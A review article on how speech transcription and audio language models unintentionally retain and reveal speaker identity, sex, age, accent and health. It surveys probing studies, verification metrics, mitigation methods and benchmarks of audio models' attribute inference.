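# Unintended identification of speakers by speech and language systems

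## What a voice carries and how speech systems process it

Unintended speaker identification happens when a speech system built for another purpose, usually transcription or conversation, recognises a person or some trait of theirs. A recording carries information about the speaker along with the words, and the models that process it preserve much of this information through at least some stages of processing. Speech technology researchers mostly treat this as a privacy problem. It is also a problem for regulators, because a law that classifies AI systems by their stated purpose can fail to account for abilities outside that purpose.

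Suppose a patient leaves a clinic a ten-second message, without giving her name, to say she can't come on Thursday and ask someone to ring her back. A transcript would tell a stranger almost nothing about her, but the recording could reveal much more. Kröger, Lutz and Raschke (2020), in *Privacy Implications of Voice and Speech Analysis*, gathered findings from several disciplines on what software can derive from recorded speech, including the speaker's identity, age, sex, geographical origin, health, emotions, socioeconomic status, and how drunk or sleepy they are. Williams, Pizzi and colleagues (2023), in *New Challenges for Content Privacy in Speech and Audio*, add details of the surroundings, such as people talking in the background, the acoustics of the room, and sounds that give away a location. These lists show what people have managed to infer from some recordings, but they don't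 give the accuracy to expect from one ten-second phone call, which varies a great deal from trait to trait.

### The physical cues

*Rethinking the frequency code*, a review of how voices signal body size, sets out phoneticians' model of the voice as a source followed by a filter. The vocal folds in the larynx vibrate and produce a buzz, and listeners hear the rate of vibration as pitch. The throat and mouth then strengthen some frequencies in the buzz, called formants, and weaken others, depending on their size and shape. Speakers move the tongue to shift the formants, which changes "ee" to "ah". A system that needs to recognize vowels therefore has to take in the formants, which also depend on the length of the speaker's vocal tract.

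Men have an average pitch of about 120 Hz and an average vocal tract length of 18 cm, compared with about 200 Hz and 15 cm for women, according to *Spontaneous Voice Gender Imitation Abilities in Adult Speakers* (Cartei, Cowles and Reby, 2012). If the vocal tract is a plain tube closed at one end, its resonances, called formants, are c/2L apart, where c is the speed of sound in the tract (35,000 cm per second) and L is its length. The predicted spacing is 972 Hz for the average man and 1,167 Hz for the average woman. When 31 British students read single words aloud, the measured averages were 1,022 Hz for men and 1,182 Hz for women. Pitch and formants together account for 98.8% of the difference listeners perceive between male and female voices.

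People learn the pronunciation, rhythm and intonation that make up an accent. *The GDPR & Speech Data* (2019) traces these habits to a speaker's region, ethnicity, social position, family and education. Age has no marker as clear as accent. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, list pitch, formants, loudness, intonation and speaking rate as features from which software can estimate age and emotion.

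Illness can make a voice less regular. *Listening to the Mind*, a review of vocal signs of illness, describes raised jitter and shimmer (small variations in pitch and loudness from one vibration to the next) in conditions that affect motor coordination or control of the vocal folds. According to *Analysis of Voice, Speech, and Language Biomarkers of Parkinson's Disease*, the disease makes speech monotonous, less clear and more often interrupted, and the vocal folds may fail to close fully. The evidence for inferring health from voice is weaker than the evidence for inferring sex, however. *Using voice and speech data in healthcare* (Malo, Bouhouita-Guermech and colleagues, 2026), a review of 65 articles, notes that voice datasets meant for clinical use are few and often incomplete.

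Of these cues, the ones that identify a person are those that last, according to *Privacy in Speech Technology* (Bäckström, 2023), a tutorial on the field. A passing bad mood doesn't single anyone out, but a lasting tendency to show moods can help to. For checking a claimed identity, a cue must also be one that the speaker can't change at will, which makes pitch a poor choice. When Cartei and colleagues asked men to sound feminine, the men's pitch rose from about 111 Hz to 162 Hz on one sentence. *Privacy Disclosure of Similarity Rank in Speech and Language Processing* (2025) ranks four kinds of evidence by how much they disclose about identity. Speaker embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes from the whole voice, disclose the most, and pitch discloses the least. The speaker's choice of words and the mix of speech sounds fall in between.

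### Where the sound is discarded

How the patient's voice is processed depends on the system that answers the call. The simplest is a transcription model, also called an automatic speech recognition (ASR) model, such as OpenAI's Whisper. Its encoder, a stack of 32 layers in the large versions, converts the waveform into a sequence of vectors, and its decoder generates text from those vectors. The numbers that a layer computes are a representation of the input. The text does not include pitch or formants, but until the decoder produces it, the model is working with representations derived from her voice.

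A cascade transcribes speech with one model and passes only the text to a language model. He and colleagues give the early versions of Alexa, Siri and ChatGPT's voice mode as examples. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) measures what is lost by comparing systems' decisions when they receive a recording with their decisions when they receive only its transcript, in 206 test conditions where the voice contains a relevant cue. For a cascade of Whisper and the language model gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Leaving the "ums" and repetitions in the transcript changed nothing. Adding tags for emotion and background sounds raised the difference slightly, to 0.06, with an uncertainty range that starts at zero. A cascade therefore withholds the voice from the language model only if the text passed to it contains nothing but words.

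The operator may still have the recording after transcription. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* tells developers to save the audio when they evaluate a system. The transcript also preserves the speaker's word choice, which itself reveals something about them.

In an end-to-end model, the language model receives a representation of the sound. *Covo-Audio Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes one such model. The encoder from Whisper, a transcription model, produces 50 vectors per second. An adapter, a small network that fits the encoder's output to the language model, halves that rate three times, to 6.25 per second. The patient's message enters the language model as about 62 vectors, without first being converted to text. Any information about the speaker that the Whisper encoder retains could therefore reach the language model. The encoders of Alibaba's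 Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni also derive from Whisper.

A model with access to the sound doesn't necessarily use it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines the acoustic surplus of a task as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), the information that the audio A gives about the right answer Y minus the information that the transcript T gives. The surplus is close to zero for sending the patient's message to the right department and large for guessing her age. Where the surplus is near zero, an end-to-end model should behave like a cascade built on the same language model. One such model, Ultravox, very nearly did when sorting news items by topic, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.93 out of 1 between its answers and the cascade's.

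On recognising emotions in television dialogue, where sound ought to help, the three open-weight end-to-end models scored between 30% and 44%, while a cascade that received only the words scored 52%. Billa calls current models of this kind expensive cascades in most deployed uses, but that description is becoming outdated. Seven months later, *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* counts eleven systems with direct access to audio whose decisions change more with the sound than the cascade's do.

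Both designs are on the market, along with a hybrid, and the patient on the phone cannot tell which one she has reached. According to its guide, OpenAI offers developers a chained pipeline, a single model that takes in and produces speech, and GPT-Live, in which one model handles the spoken exchange and delegates the reasoning to a separate backend, which may be a text workflow the developer already has.

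### Attributes, verification and identification

A system that still has a recording of a speaker's voice can do three things with it. Attribute inference estimates a trait, such as whether she is over sixty or grew up in Glasgow, without necessarily establishing who she is. Speaker verification decides whether two recordings come from the same person. For example, when a caller says she is Mrs Murray, the system compares her voice with a recording of Mrs Murray from last year. Speaker identification decides which of several known people is speaking, such as which of a clinic's 4,000 patients left a message without giving a name. Attribute inference works on people the system has never heard before, because its training examples can all come from other speakers. Verification and identification need an earlier recording of the person.

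Verification usually relies on speaker embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when the recordings come from the same person. *Quantifying Cross-Lingual Transfer in Paralinguistic Speech Tasks* (2026) uses a common method. The researchers first train a network to tell a fixed set of speakers apart, then remove its final layer, which identifies those speakers. They average the vectors from the remaining network over the whole recording and scale the result to length one. Two embeddings can then be compared by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. Because the final layer is gone, the method works on people who were not in the training set. In their tests, the researchers paired different speakers only with others of the same sex, because a network that had only learned to tell men from women would otherwise have scored well.

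The recordings that an examiner already holds of a known person are enrolment utterances, and the recordings to match against them are trial utterances. The examiner sets a threshold and declares a match whenever the similarity exceeds it. A low threshold lets in strangers, and a high one turns away the right person. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the two mistakes are equally frequent, the measure that Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026) use in their account of the 2024 VoicePrivacy Challenge, a competition in disguising voices. Take 20 pairs of recordings from the same speaker and 200 pairs from different speakers, with invented results:

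| Threshold | Same-speaker pairs missed | Different-speaker pairs falsely matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 of 20 (5%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| 0.6 | 2 of 20 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| 0.7 | 5 of 20 (25%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |

The EER is 10%. Random guessing would give an EER of 50%, so anyone trying to hide a voice wants the figure as close to 50% as possible. The 10% applies only to one recogniser on one set of recordings, and because it is an average, the system may still recognise some people every time. It also understates how hard it is to find one speaker among many. If the clinic compared the nameless message with all 4,000 patients and kept everyone who scored above 0.6, it would have a 90% chance of including the right woman, but it would also include about 400 wrong people.

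### Contained, recoverable, reported

People who say that a model "knows" who is speaking may mean any of three things. The first is that the model's representations contain the information, meaning that their values differ systematically from speaker to speaker. The second is that a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on the representations of a frozen model, can recover the information. The third is that the model's output includes that information when a user asks for it.

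Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Heard but Not Heeded*, measured how far the second and third can diverge, using speaking style instead of identity. Their recordings contain the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispered. They trained probes on all speakers but one and tested them on the one left out. At the best layers, the probes classified the style correctly 82–85% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. When asked to describe the tone, Qwen2.5-Omni was right 53.7% of the time, Chroma-4B 22.6% and Qwen2-Audio 19.7%. In Qwen2-Audio, a probe still reached 78–80% throughout the language model, so the information was still present just before the model answered.

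Some of that gap may be a measurement artefact. The probe was trained on exactly seven labels, whereas the models answered in free text that the researchers then sorted into categories. All three models scored below 6% on "confused", which Koduru and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of judging that style automatically. But sorting errors would have to be very common to turn 80% into 20%. The study didn't test identity or accent, so the result may not hold for them.

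One of the three claims can support another without the reverse being true. A probe that succeeds on new speakers shows that the information is present, but a failed probe shows little, since a stronger one might succeed. A model's report is limited evidence because it may be based on the words rather than the voice. Given the sentence "Go to hell!", Chroma-4B described the tone as angry in all seven styles, including laughter. A refusal proves nothing about ability, since providers train some models to decline such questions.

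Which claim matters depends on how much access someone has to the system. An engineer at the company that runs the clinic's phone system may be able to read the internal vectors, and could then use a probe to extract information about the speaker. Someone with just the chat interface can get that information only if the model answers their question.

### What "unintended" means

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, gave an early general account of the phenomenon, using images and text instead of speech. They call it overlearning when a model trained for one simple objective also learns to recognise sensitive attributes outside that objective. They trained a network to classify face photographs by gender, with 98.8% accuracy, then trained a second classifier on the network's last internal layer to identify the person. The second classifier was right 33.7%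 of the time, against 1.4% for guessing, although the first network had never been trained on people's identities. They trained another gender classifier only on faces of a single race, and could still use its representations to infer race in photographs of four races, almost as well as when the training faces were of several races. On regulation, they concluded that nobody can determine everything a trained model has learned, so a company can't disclose it all or ask users to consent to it.

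A trait can be unintended because it was not a training target or because the provider didn't offer the product for that use. Whisper was trained to produce text, so anything its representations hold about the patient's age is unintended in the first sense. In audio language models, one sense increasingly applies without the other. *Covo-Audio Technical Report* lists recognising "how and by whom it is spoken" among the abilities Tencent trained for, with question-and-answer data on speakers' sex and emotions. *MiDashengLM* (2025) includes thousands of hours of speaker verification data in its training material, and *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (2026) reports fine-tuning on speaker data and tests of sex, age and speaker verification. If a clinic installed such a model to take messages, identifying the patient's sex would be an unintended use, even though the model was deliberately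 trained to do it.

Sometimes neither sense applies, because speaker identification is an advertised feature. OpenAI's transcription guide, *Speech to text*, describes a model that labels who speaks when and can match voices to up to four known people, using reference clips of two to ten seconds. OpenAI has deprecated the model and will shut it down on February 26, 2027. The transcription model it now recommends, gpt-transcribe, returns the text and the languages it detected.

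## Speaker information inside transcription models

### Why the voice survives training on words

Developers train a transcription model on recordings paired with transcripts, adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the predicted text departs from the transcript. In *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR*, Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) write out the loss of a typical model of the time, and every term in it concerns the predicted characters. The loss therefore doesn't penalize an encoder for producing output that reveals the speaker.

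Information about the speaker's voice can also help the encoder distinguish vowels. Because formants vary with the speaker's vocal tract, the same frequency can belong to one vowel in a man's speech and another in a child's. An encoder that estimates the type of voice can correct for this difference. The estimate may be unnecessary after the correction, but no term in the training loss rewards removing it.

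Training also puts some pressure on a transcription model to discard speaker information, because the correct transcript is the same whoever speaks. A model does better if it turns different people's versions of a word into similar vectors. In *What does a network layer hear?*, Li, Yuan and Lee (2019) synthesised speech from the representations at each layer of a transcription model. The speakers sounded more alike at deeper layers.

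Srivastava and colleagues measured the loss of speaker information on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Given the model's input features, a classifier identified the correct speaker out of 251 in 93.1% of cases. Given the encoder's output, its accuracy fell to 46.3%, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. The equal error rate for verifying other speakers rose from 5.7% to 23.1%. Training on words therefore removed much of the speaker information, but the error rate remained well below the 50% expected from random guessing.

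### How a probing experiment works

Suppose an engineer wants to know whether layer 22 of Whisper's encoder contains information about the patient's accent. She first freezes the model so that her later steps can't add information to it. She then runs a few thousand recordings with known accents through the encoder and saves layer 22's output. In the large versions of Whisper, a ten-second recording gives about 500 vectors of 1,280 numbers each. She averages these over time to get one vector of the same size for a recording of any length.

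Next she trains the probe. The simplest kind is linear. It computes Wh + b, where h is the averaged vector, W holds one row of weights per accent and b holds one offset per accent, and it chooses the accent with the highest score. For four accents the probe has 5,124 adjustable numbers, compared with about 1.5 billion in Whisper. She then tests it on recordings she kept out of the training. Repeating the procedure for every layer shows where in the model a trait is easiest to read.

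In *Beyond Transcription* (2026), Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues used probes to detect speakers' gender and accent from the 32-layer encoder of Whisper-large-v3. Their best gender probe was 94.6% accurate, at layer 25. Their best accent probe, which distinguished Indian, New Zealand, South African and Welsh Valleys speakers, was 97.0% accurate, at layer 22. The accent figure means less if some people appear in both the training and test recordings, because a probe can then recognise individual speakers instead of their accents.

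Averaging over time can also hide information. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) compared four kinds of gender probe on the same representations, using F1, a 0-to-100 score that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. Probes on time-averaged vectors had a mean score of 76.2. A probe that learned how much weight to give each moment of the recording scored 85.8, and it relied mainly on the beginning. A low score from averaged vectors may therefore be due more to the averaging than to the model.

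### Layer by layer

The largest survey, *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chiu, Fung and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 self-supervised models from the wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT, UniSpeech-SAT and WavLM families. Such models learn from untranscribed audio, typically by predicting masked stretches of it, and developers often fine-tune them for transcription later. The researchers trained a probe, a small neural network, on the averaged output of each layer to tell apart all 1,327 speakers in the recordings. The accuracies below come from the 23,603 validation recordings because the final test set had only 200.

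Using each model's best layer, the probe correctly identified the speaker in between 71.7% (HuBERT-Base) and 98.6% (WavLM-Large) of cases. Guessing would be correct less than 0.1% of the time. Chiu and colleagues also probed five speaker embeddings built for speaker verification, which scored between 98.0% and 98.4%. WavLM-Large therefore matched specialised systems on this task without being trained to identify speakers, although its developers designed its training around noisy recordings and overlapping voices.

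Pitch was easiest to read from the first layer or two, and speaking rate mostly from the later ones, while gender was easy to read throughout. Speaker identity usually peaked early and then declined. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) had described a similar rise and fall, and suggested that the last layers specialise in the sounds of the language and discard information about the speaker because the models learn to predict units of speech.

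Chiu and colleagues found an unexpected exception in some of the Large and XLarge models, where accuracy on speaker identity rose again in the last layers. They don't establish why. The probe was trained and tested on the same 1,327 people, so the result doesn't show that those layers would help to recognise anyone new. Still, it means developers can't assume that the last layer of a large model contains no information that identifies the speaker.

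Whisper, which was trained on transcripts, seems to keep information about the speaker through most of its encoder. In *Layer-Wise Probing of Paralinguistic Attributes in Fine-Tuned Whisper for Kazakh Speech*, Aldabergen, Kynabay and Kadyrov (2026) used about an hour of speech from 31 people to probe all 12 encoder layers of a small Whisper model they had fine-tuned to transcribe Kazakh. Probes for gender were nearly perfect at almost every layer when tested on speakers who weren't in their training data. Probes for identity, tested on new recordings of the same 31 people, were nearly perfect in layers 2 to 5 and somewhat worse in later layers. Probes that sorted speakers into five age groups were less accurate.

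The peak for identity may not be real. The layers differed significantly in an overall test, but the effect was tiny (0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1), and no two layers differed significantly once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The age result is weaker still, because a fifth of 31 speakers is about six people, too few to represent five age groups. Aldabergen and colleagues also didn't probe the original Whisper, so their study can't show what the Kazakh fine-tuning changed.

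Stuhlmann and Saxer (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Transformer Layers in Wav2Vec 2.0, XLS-R, and Whisper*, examined original models, using 50 speakers of five languages. They measured how closely each layer's vectors correlated with speaker labels. In wav2vec 2.0 and XLS-R, a related model trained on 128 languages, the correlation was highest in layers 1 to 5 of 24 and fell towards the end. In Whisper it rose over the first five layers and then stayed roughly level, peaking at layer 13. Audio language models such as Qwen2-Audio take their input from the end of a Whisper encoder, so they receive vectors in which the speaker information hasn't faded.

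### Turning a transcription model into a speaker identifier

Stuhlmann and Saxer also fine-tuned all three encoders to identify 110 people, using 100 clips of about five seconds from each person, or about eight minutes of speech. Wav2vec 2.0 reached 91.1% accuracy after 11 hours of training, XLS-R 89.7% after 10.5 hours and Whisper 87.0% after 62 hours. The scores can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers were aiming for about 90% with each. When they used a search program to find how many layers to keep, the result was 7 for wav2vec 2.0, 3 for XLS-R and 16 for Whisper.

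Emon, Salek and Alam (2025), in *Whisper Speaker Identification*, retrained Whisper's encoder to produce speaker embeddings. On recordings in several languages, their system had lower equal error rates than three established speaker recognisers. Someone can therefore turn a free transcription model into a good speaker recogniser.

Fine-tuning a transcription model to recognise speakers doesn't show how much speaker information the model contained beforehand. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and the recording still contains the full voice, so the network can learn to extract features it used to discard. A network that starts from random weights can also learn to recognise speakers, which is how engineers build ordinary speaker recognisers. To show that the transcription training helped, a researcher would have to fine-tune the same network from random weights and compare the results. A probe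 trained on a frozen encoder avoids this problem because it can only use what the encoder already computes.

Stuhlmann and Saxer found that Whisper's layers grouped recordings by speaker less well after fine-tuning than before. They suggest this may be because there was too little fine-tuning data for so large a model. Judging Whisper by its fine-tuned version would therefore have underestimated how well the original model groups recordings by speaker.

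### Translation models that lose the speaker's gender

Models trained to produce text differ in which speaker traits they keep. Fucci and colleagues studied translation from English speech into French, Italian and Spanish, where the correct wording can depend on the speaker's gender. In French, for example, "born" in "I was born" is *né* for a man and *née* for a woman. In the test sentences, the voice was the only cue to the correct form. The speakers had stated their own pronouns, and no speaker appeared in both the training and the test recordings.

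One of the three models is a traditional encoder-decoder that was trained on speech translation as a single task. The other two, ZeroSwot and SeamlessM4T, connect a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter. The table gives averages over the three languages. Guessing would give an F1 of about 50 on these balanced recordings.

| Model | Gender probe before the adapter (F1) | Gender probe on the final speech representation (F1) | Correct gender for women's words in the translation |
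|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | no adapter | 94.6 | 78.5% |
| ZeroSwot | 89.6 | 61.4 | 50.7% |
| SeamlessM4T | 68.5 | 54.0 | 14.3% |

The adapters removed most of the information the probe could detect. ZeroSwot's training may explain this, but Fucci and colleagues leave the cause open. Its developers trained the speech side to match the vectors that the text translator computes from written words. Written words contain no information about a speaker's voice, so this loss does penalise keeping that information. Not all adapters have this effect. In the speaking-style experiment with Qwen2-Audio, probes still worked throughout the language model, which comes after the adapter.

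When the models lost information about the speaker's gender, they mostly used masculine forms, so women got worse translations. Across models and languages, the probe's score predicted the accuracy of gender in the translation almost perfectly (R² = 0.99), but the nine data points come from only three models, so this is weaker evidence than it looks. Models also don't always use the gender information they contain. In the Spanish test, the encoder-decoder used a masculine form in 33 cases where the probe had correctly identified a woman, and made the opposite mistake with men in only four. Some of the errors involved words such as "professor" and "goalkeeper".

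### What remains at each stage of a pipeline

When an encoder feeds a language model, a researcher can probe the encoder's output, the adapter's output or any layer of the language model. In *Sensitive Speaker Attribute Leakage in Speech–LLM Pipelines*, Sepanta and Brutti (2026) trained classifiers at different stages to recover demographic and emotional traits, and also tried to mask chosen traits. How much they could recover and how well the masking worked depended on both the stage and the trait. An audit that tests for gender at the encoder is therefore a poor guide to how much can be recovered about age or emotion at later stages.

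Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, tested for speaker identity inside the language models of Moshi and their own version of SALM-Duplex, which both listen continuously, even while talking. They trained a speaker recogniser on the vectors at different layers and measured its equal error rate on other speakers from LibriSpeech. They ran SALM-Duplex with two different encoders, one from a transcription model and one that, like Moshi's, converts sound into discrete codes from which a decoder can rebuild the speech.

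| Model and encoder | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALM-Duplex, encoder from a transcription model | 24.6% | 28.6% | 32.1% |
| SALM-Duplex, encoder for rebuilding speech | 7.5% | 14.0% | 20.1% |
| Moshi, encoder for rebuilding speech | 7.3% | 5.6% | 6.4% |

With the transcription encoder, the speaker recogniser made far more mistakes, which fits the earlier finding that training on words discards some information about the voice. Kuzmin and colleagues attribute the difference to the transcription training, but one encoder's output is continuous and the other's is discrete, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. In SALM-Duplex, speaker information decreases somewhat from layer to layer, while in Moshi the last layer contains about as much as the first.

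In both models with speech-rebuilding encoders, recordings became much easier to link to a speaker within the first few turns of a conversation. The figures in the table are minimum estimates of the leakage, since a stronger recogniser might do better.

### Training the speaker out

An obvious remedy is to add a term to the loss that penalises keeping information about the speaker's voice. Srivastava and colleagues attached a second branch to the encoder and trained that branch to identify the speaker from the encoder's output. At the same time, they trained the encoder to keep the words recoverable and make the branch fail. The encoder and the text decoders minimise L_asr − αL_spk, where L_asr is the transcription loss, L_spk is the speaker branch's loss and α sets the weight given to hiding the speaker. The speaker branch minimises L_spk.

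With α at 2, a classifier's accuracy among the 251 training speakers fell from 46.3% to 2.5%, while the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words per hundred spoken) rose from 10.9% to 12.5%. But the encoder's supposedly private output made people outside the training set slightly easier to recognise. When the researchers trained a separate speaker recogniser on that output and tested it on such people, its equal error rate fell from 23.1% to 19.6%.

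Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the adversarial branch may have been too weak, trained on too few speakers, or hampered by being trained for a task other than verification. Whatever the cause, the encoder had learned only to keep that branch from identifying the training speakers. Evaluating such a method against the same branch used in training will therefore overstate its effectiveness.

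Redundancy is another obstacle to removing speaker information. In *What do End-to-End Speech Models Learn about Speaker, Language and Channel Information?*, Chowdhury, Durrani and Ali (2021) probed four speech models, none built for transcription, and found that about 1–5% of the neurons were enough to classify gender. Such small groups existed in every part of the network, so deleting one would leave many others.

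Later work has done better on narrower goals. *Reducing Speaker Residual by Considering Pinhole Effect in Voice Anonymization* (2026) concerns the internal features of anonymisers, systems that disguise a voice. Fine-tuning one anonymiser cut a probe's accuracy on its learned features for pitch and rhythm from 36.9% to 9.3%. Results also improved in separate speaker-recognition tests on the finished speech, so the gain wasn't limited to the probe.

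In *Towards Privacy-Preserving ASR* (2026), Ok, Han and colleagues tried to make a transcription model forget five people from its training data, as a company might have to do when someone withdraws consent. They found the centre of each person's cluster of vectors at the sixth layer of a HuBERT model, then retrained the encoder to move that person's recordings away from the centre while still transcribing everyone else. To test the result, they used a classifier that predicts from the encoder's vectors whether a speaker was in the training data. On new recordings of the five, its accuracy fell from 60.1% to 52.6%, close to the 52.7% for a model never trained on them. The word error rate for the five rose only from 8.9% to 9.6%, whereas two cruder methods left the model unable to transcribe them at all.

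This removes evidence that a person was in the training data. It isn't meant to stop the encoder from representing voices, so it doesn't help the patient who calls the clinic and was never in that data.

### Could the probe have learned the task by itself?

Most of the evidence above depends on probes. With enough capacity and labelled examples, a probe might learn the task itself, and a high score would then reflect the probe more than the model. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using text. They gave every word a random label and trained the same probe to predict those labels. Because the labels are meaningless, the probe should succeed only by memorising them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the random one. A probe that scores 95%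 on the real labels and 60% on the random ones has a selectivity of 35 points. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than larger probes of similar accuracy.

Tests with random labels can mislead, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, although other tests had suggested that it was the most selective probe in the comparison. The researchers traced the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. A representation that identifies the word does contain this information, because each word always has the same random label.

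Speech has the same difficulty. If a researcher gave each of the 31 Kazakh speakers a random label and tested on new recordings of the same people, a probe could succeed by recognising the speakers, which is the ability under study. For traits such as gender and age, a better control is to test on people who weren't in the probe's training data. The probe couldn't predict random labels for those people, so if it predicts their actual traits reliably above chance, it must be using something that voices in the same group share.

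The objection matters less for privacy than for theories about how models work. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) defines leakage as I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z), the amount by which seeing the representation Z reduces uncertainty about a sensitive trait S. No probe, however powerful, can get more information about a new recording than Z contains. Extracting the trait may depend heavily on a large probe, but an attacker can train one too.

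Recording conditions are a more serious problem. If every clip of a person comes from the same phone in the same room, a probe can score well by recognising the phone. Chowdhury and colleagues found information about the recording channel throughout the networks they studied. Both the Kazakh identity test and Stuhlmann and Saxer's experiments use Common Voice, whose volunteers record themselves on their own devices. Neither study reports a test across devices.

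The main studies differ in which of these explanations they can rule out:

| Study | People in the test recordings | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | Same as in probe training | Purpose-built speaker embeddings |
| Aldabergen and colleagues, identity | Same as in probe training | Linear against non-linear probes |
| Aldabergen and colleagues, age and gender | New | Linear against non-linear probes |
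| Fucci and colleagues | New | Same model before and after the adapter |
| Srivastava and colleagues, verification | New | The model's input features |
| Kuzmin and colleagues | New | Same dialogue model with another encoder |

None of these studies reports a control with random labels. But in the Kazakh study, the non-linear probes were no better overall than the linear ones, so the probe's capacity is unlikely to explain the scores.

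Ok and colleagues ran the most direct control by training a second model on the same data without the five people. In the early layers of both models, their classifier separated those five from other speakers more than 80% of the time, so the separation there comes from the sound of the voices rather than from memorization. At the sixth layer, accuracy was 75% in the model trained on the five and 52%, close to chance, in the other.

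## Age, health and origin as inferred by conversational audio models

A clinic receptionist who can't run a probe can still upload a patient's voice message to an audio language model and ask how old the caller is, where she comes from and whether she is ill. Three recent benchmarks measure how often models answer such questions correctly. Most models identify the speaker's sex correctly nearly every time. They often do better than chance on age and accent, though the margin depends heavily on the scoring method. On health, their accuracy is close to chance in the better-controlled tests.

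### How the benchmarks work

In *HearSay Benchmark*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on 22,064 audio clips, mostly from public lecture videos. A software agent compiled a profile of each speaker from official biographies and public records. The researchers discarded anything the agent had only deduced and checked the rest against the source text. They used existing datasets for weight, health and some of the age labels.

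The prompt tells the model that it is a "Forensic Vocal Profiler" and instructs it to ignore the words and give its best inference about one attribute. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then marks the response as right, wrong or a refusal, and refusals count as wrong. The table's guessing column assumes that the categories in the paper's examples are complete and equally common.

| Attribute | Guessing | Average of nine open models | Best single model | Refusals, nine open models | Refusals, GPT-4o-Audio |
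|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50% | 92.9% | 96.4% (MERaLiON) | 0.6% | 63.4% |
| Age | 25% | 30.5% | 50.3% (MiniCPM-o 2.6) | 0.8% | 25.9% |
| Accent | 14% | 25.9% | 54.1% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.1% | 54.4% |
| Health | 50% | 42.9% | 49.6% (MERaLiON) | 10.2% | 20.2% |
| Weight | 25% | 25.0% | 43.8% (Phi-4) | 11.5% | 100% |
| Education | 25% | 14.5% | 58.3% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) | 5.3% | 65.0% |
| Social stratum | 33% | 26.6% | 47.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 4.9% | 49.3% |
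| Income | 33% | 25.9% | 61.2% (Qwen3-Omni-Flash) | 20.1% | 94.2% |

The paper's headline figure of 92.89% for gender is the average for the nine models it lists as open-source. The four closed models averaged 65.94%, mainly because GPT-4o-Audio often refused. On several other attributes the average model did no better than guessing, so the high scores came from particular models.

For *AudioPrivacy*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,000 native Chinese speakers, who recorded themselves at home on their own phones. They talked about topics of their choice, sang, coughed, laughed, clapped and walked up and down stairs, producing 227 hours of audio. The researchers collected 11 attributes, including age, sex and region, but not health. They trained on 800 speakers and tested on 100 others.

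Each result is the gain over a fixed answer given without hearing the audio. For categories, the gain is 1 − (1 − F1)/(1 − F1_common), where F1 is the model's average score across the categories and F1_common is the score for always naming the most common one. For numbers such as age, the gain is 1 − E/E_mid, where E is the model's average error and E_mid is the average error from always giving the middle of the range. If the fixed answer were wrong about age by 15 years on average, a gain of 21% would mean the model was wrong by about 12 years.

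For categories, random guessing can beat this baseline. With equal numbers of men and women, always answering "male" gives an average F1 of 33 out of 100, but flipping a coin gives about 50, which counts as a gain of 25%. Picking at random among seven equally common regions gives a gain of 11%.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Man Behind the Sound*, asked four models plain questions, such as "Please infer the age of the speaker in the audio", about recordings from public datasets. For a more elaborate experiment, they created 120 profiles, 80 of invented people and 40 of characters from recent American television dramas. The clips for each invented person came from different sources, with the voices altered to match where necessary.

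In that experiment, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet guided an audio model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Claude suggested what to listen for, wrote true-or-false questions to check each answer, and combined the results from several clips. The researchers call this method Gifts.

### Age

A voice reflects a speaker's chronological age only loosely. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue against predicting exact age, because voices stay fairly stable from early adulthood until about 60 and human listeners also judge age in broad bands. Their set of speaker-profiling classifiers, *Vox-Profile*, therefore uses three age groups, with boundaries at 30 and 60.

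Estimates of general models' abilities vary widely, even for the same model. When *The Man Behind the Sound* asked Qwen2-Audio to choose the speaker's decade of life, from the twenties to the sixties, it was right 68.0% of the time, compared with 17.3% for random guessing. In *HearSay*, the same model scored 23.2%.

The recordings may explain part of the difference. The 68.0% comes from Common Voice, a public collection with age labels. *Zero-Shot Cognitive Impairment Detection from Speech Using AudioLLM* (Shahin, Ahmed and Epps, 2025) lists age prediction among Qwen2-Audio's training tasks, so the model may have trained on some of these recordings. *The Man Behind the Sound* also gives no score for always guessing the most common decade, which would be higher than the score for random guessing if the decades were unevenly represented.

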